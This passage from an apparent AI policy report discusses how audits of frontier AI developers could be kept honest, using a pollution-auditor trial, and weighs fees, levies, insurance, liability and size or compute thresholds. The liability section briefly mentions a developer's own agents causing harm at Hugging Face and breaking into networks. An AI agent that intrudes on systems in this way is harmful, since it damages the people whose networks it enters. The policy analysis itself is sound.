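Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

| Result | Old system | New system |
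|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | About 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors placed just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that back-checks placed in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of particulate readings exceeded the limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. The new system removed most, but not all, of the false reports. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms choosing to take part.

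About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. It disconnected plants or threatened to close them in over 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had much less to fear from an accurate audit.

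The researchers estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but considered these figures far from definitive. They couldn't separate the effects of the new system's four parts, because every plant in the system got all of them. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not randomized the timing.

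### How far the result carries over to AI

The trial is strong evidence that ordinary safeguards, including certification and limits on repeat contracts, may not be enough if a company chooses and pays its own auditor. The result is relevant to Illinois's law and to the White House accord, whose signatories each hire an auditor. AI auditors may not falsify as many results as the pollution auditors did, because they will work for a few closely watched companies and an exposed falsehood could ruin an auditor's reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may matter more in a market with few firms, but note that it has failed to keep reporting reliable in some concentrated American markets.

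Back-checks are harder for AI than for pollution. A pollution reading has a unit, a standard method and a legal limit, and a second team could usually repeat it within a couple of weeks. Whether a developer's safeguards are adequate is partly a matter of judgement. Capability tests are easier to repeat, but their results vary by chance. If two honest testers each make ten attempts at the same task with a model whose true success rate is 50%, their success counts will differ by three or more about 26% of the time. A bonus for matching the second tester would partly reward luck. Reviewers could instead check whether an auditor read the logs it claimed to have read, counted cheating correctly and left out no failed tests, because these questions have more definite answers.

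Random assignment would also need changes. The trial used several dozen audit firms, but only a few organizations may have the skills and security to audit a frontier developer, and they would need months to learn its systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where it takes time to learn a client's business. A regulator could assign each developer an auditor from an approved list for three years, bar the developer from dismissing it without good cause, and then assign a different one. With only five developers, checking a random 20% of audits would mean checking one developer a year. Repeating a sample of the work in every audit would be fairer and harder to predict.

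Accurate audits changed the plants' behaviour partly because the regulator acted on serious violations. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is a much weaker threat to a large AI company than losing electricity was to a textile plant. An honest audit could still help customers and legislators, but the trial doesn't show that better information alone makes companies safer.

### Fees, levies and taxes

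A developer could pay a fee to the public body that tests its model. American drug companies have paid similar fees to the FDA since 1992, and the money has helped the agency hire reviewers. Fees from AI developers would let testing capacity grow with the number of models, and taxpayers wouldn't have to pay for the review of a private product. But an agency that relies on fees may worry about displeasing the companies that pay them. In a voluntary scheme, a fee would also give developers another reason not to take part.

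An industry levy avoids that last problem, because every covered developer pays whether or not it submits a model. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the state's AI law, already recovers its operating costs from the banks and insurers it supervises. The formula for dividing the levy greatly affects how much smaller developers pay. Suppose five developers share a testing budget of $80 million, about the size of UK AISI's, and one has revenue of $500 million while the other four have $20 billion each. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $16 million, which is 3.2% of the smallest company's revenue and 0.08% of a larger one's. If they paid in proportion to revenue, each would pay about 0.1% of its revenue, which is about $500,000 for the smallest and nearly $20 million for each of the others.

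In Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*, Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of the cyber insurer Cowbell, suggested a public-private body that the AI companies would fund and the government would back with regulatory authority. He thought the government couldn't effectively oversee frontier models on its own. He didn't specify the body's design, but it could collect the levy, keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them and repeat part of their work, which would reproduce much of the Gujarat system.

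Gupta's proposed body would be independent only if the companies couldn't use their money to control it. If they could withhold contributions or choose most of the board, it would have the same conflict of interest as an auditor hired by one developer, and the companies could also use it against a new rival. A law could reduce this risk by making the payments compulsory, setting them by formula and barring developers' current employees from the board. The board that oversees financial auditors is a partial model because public companies have to fund it but don't choose its members.

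Taxes give developers the least control over a tester's income, and are a reasonable way to pay for work that protects everyone. They also make the tester depend on politicians. A president who dislikes its findings can propose cutting its budget, and a legislature can demand more tests without paying for them. Voters may fairly ask why they should subsidize checks on some of the world's most valuable companies. A mixed system could use a levy for routine tests and taxes for classified work, emergencies, and research such as large laboratory trials.

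### Insurance

An insurer that has to pay for an AI incident has a financial reason to find out how likely one is. It could choose its own auditor, charge careful developers less and refuse to cover a company that doesn't monitor its agents. This would separate the auditor from the developer without a new government agency. But an insurer may want to keep the findings private, so the law would have to specify which ones the public can see.

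Insurance premiums would be hard to set because there have been so few serious incidents. A 1% annual chance of a $100 million claim means an expected loss of $1 million a year, while a 10% chance means $10 million. An insurer with little evidence for either figure may charge a very high premium or exclude AI incidents. One flaw in a popular model could also harm thousands of customers at once, whereas car accidents mostly happen independently.

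Insurance also does little about the largest harms. An insurer that covers a developer for up to $100 million has no financial interest in whether an incident costs others $1 billion or $10 billion. The United States addressed a similar problem in nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than their policies cover. The act also limits their total liability, so the public bears part of the risk of an extreme accident. A similar scheme for AI could compensate people quickly, but each developer would have less reason to prevent a disaster that others would help pay for.

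### Liability

Liability makes a developer pay after its model has caused harm. This gives the developer a reason to take precautions without a regulator having to decide in advance which ones are best. Liability can also compensate victims, which a fine doesn't necessarily do. Under a negligence rule, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability would remove that requirement, which would help someone who can prove that an agent broke into their network but can't see the developer's internal records.

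Strict liability is easiest to justify when a developer's own agents cause the harm, as at Hugging Face, because the developer chose to run them and controlled the safeguards. The case for it is less clear when a customer deliberately bypasses those safeguards to attack someone. Making the developer pay for all such harm could discourage useful cyber models, but the developer would have less reason to stop foreseeable misuse if it paid for none. A court could divide responsibility according to what each party knew and controlled.

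Lawsuits work poorly for very small and very large losses. For small losses, a law could require the developer to repay reasonable investigation and repair costs through a simple claims process. Victims would then have a right to what Clayton demanded of Anthropic. For very large losses, a company can't pay more than it owns, so a developer with $1 billion in assets stands to lose the same amount whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $100 billion.

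Developers still need to disclose incidents even if they are liable for them. A victim who never learns whose agent caused an intrusion can't sue, and an insurer can't price the risk of incidents that nobody reports. A developer that expects to pay for everything it reveals may look less hard for incidents. Penalties for hiding an incident therefore have to cost a company more than it could save by staying silent.

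### Size thresholds

Fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of a developer's revenue if it earns $500 million a year, but 10% if it earns $10 million. California's legislators responded to this concern by amending SB 53 before they passed it. A summary of the amendments from the California Legislature says that developers with less than $500 million in revenue would publish a less demanding transparency report. The amendments also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for the companies the bill covers.

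Revenue is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford, but not to what its model can do. A well-funded new developer can train a powerful model before it has many customers, and a developer that gives its model's weights away may earn little from them. A sharp revenue threshold can also impose much heavier duties on a company that earns one more dollar. Legislators could phase in expensive duties, such as annual audits, as revenue rises, and require incident reporting from any developer whose model has a specified dangerous ability.

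Computing thresholds are based on the size of the training run rather than the company's income or the model's ability. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected that the thresholds in the Commerce proposal might miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. Estimates from Epoch AI support the concern about missing high-performing models.

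| Model | Estimated operations used in training | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 150 |

If these estimates are right, only Grok 4 exceeds the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, although the other two models score at least as well. DeepSeek V4-Pro also falls just below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Epoch AI marks the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative. The table suggests that models of similar ability can fall on opposite sides of a fixed computing threshold, but it doesn't establish which model is best, because the uncertainty ranges of the three scores overlap.

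Omaar's concern about open-source projects is weaker for now. According to California's Senate analysis, companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training runs above the threshold, which few volunteer projects could afford. The concern would grow if computing became much cheaper and the threshold stayed the same, or if legislators lowered it to catch efficient models. Legislators could then require a cheap initial test to find which models need closer examination, and use an industry levy to pay for the full tests of small developers' models.
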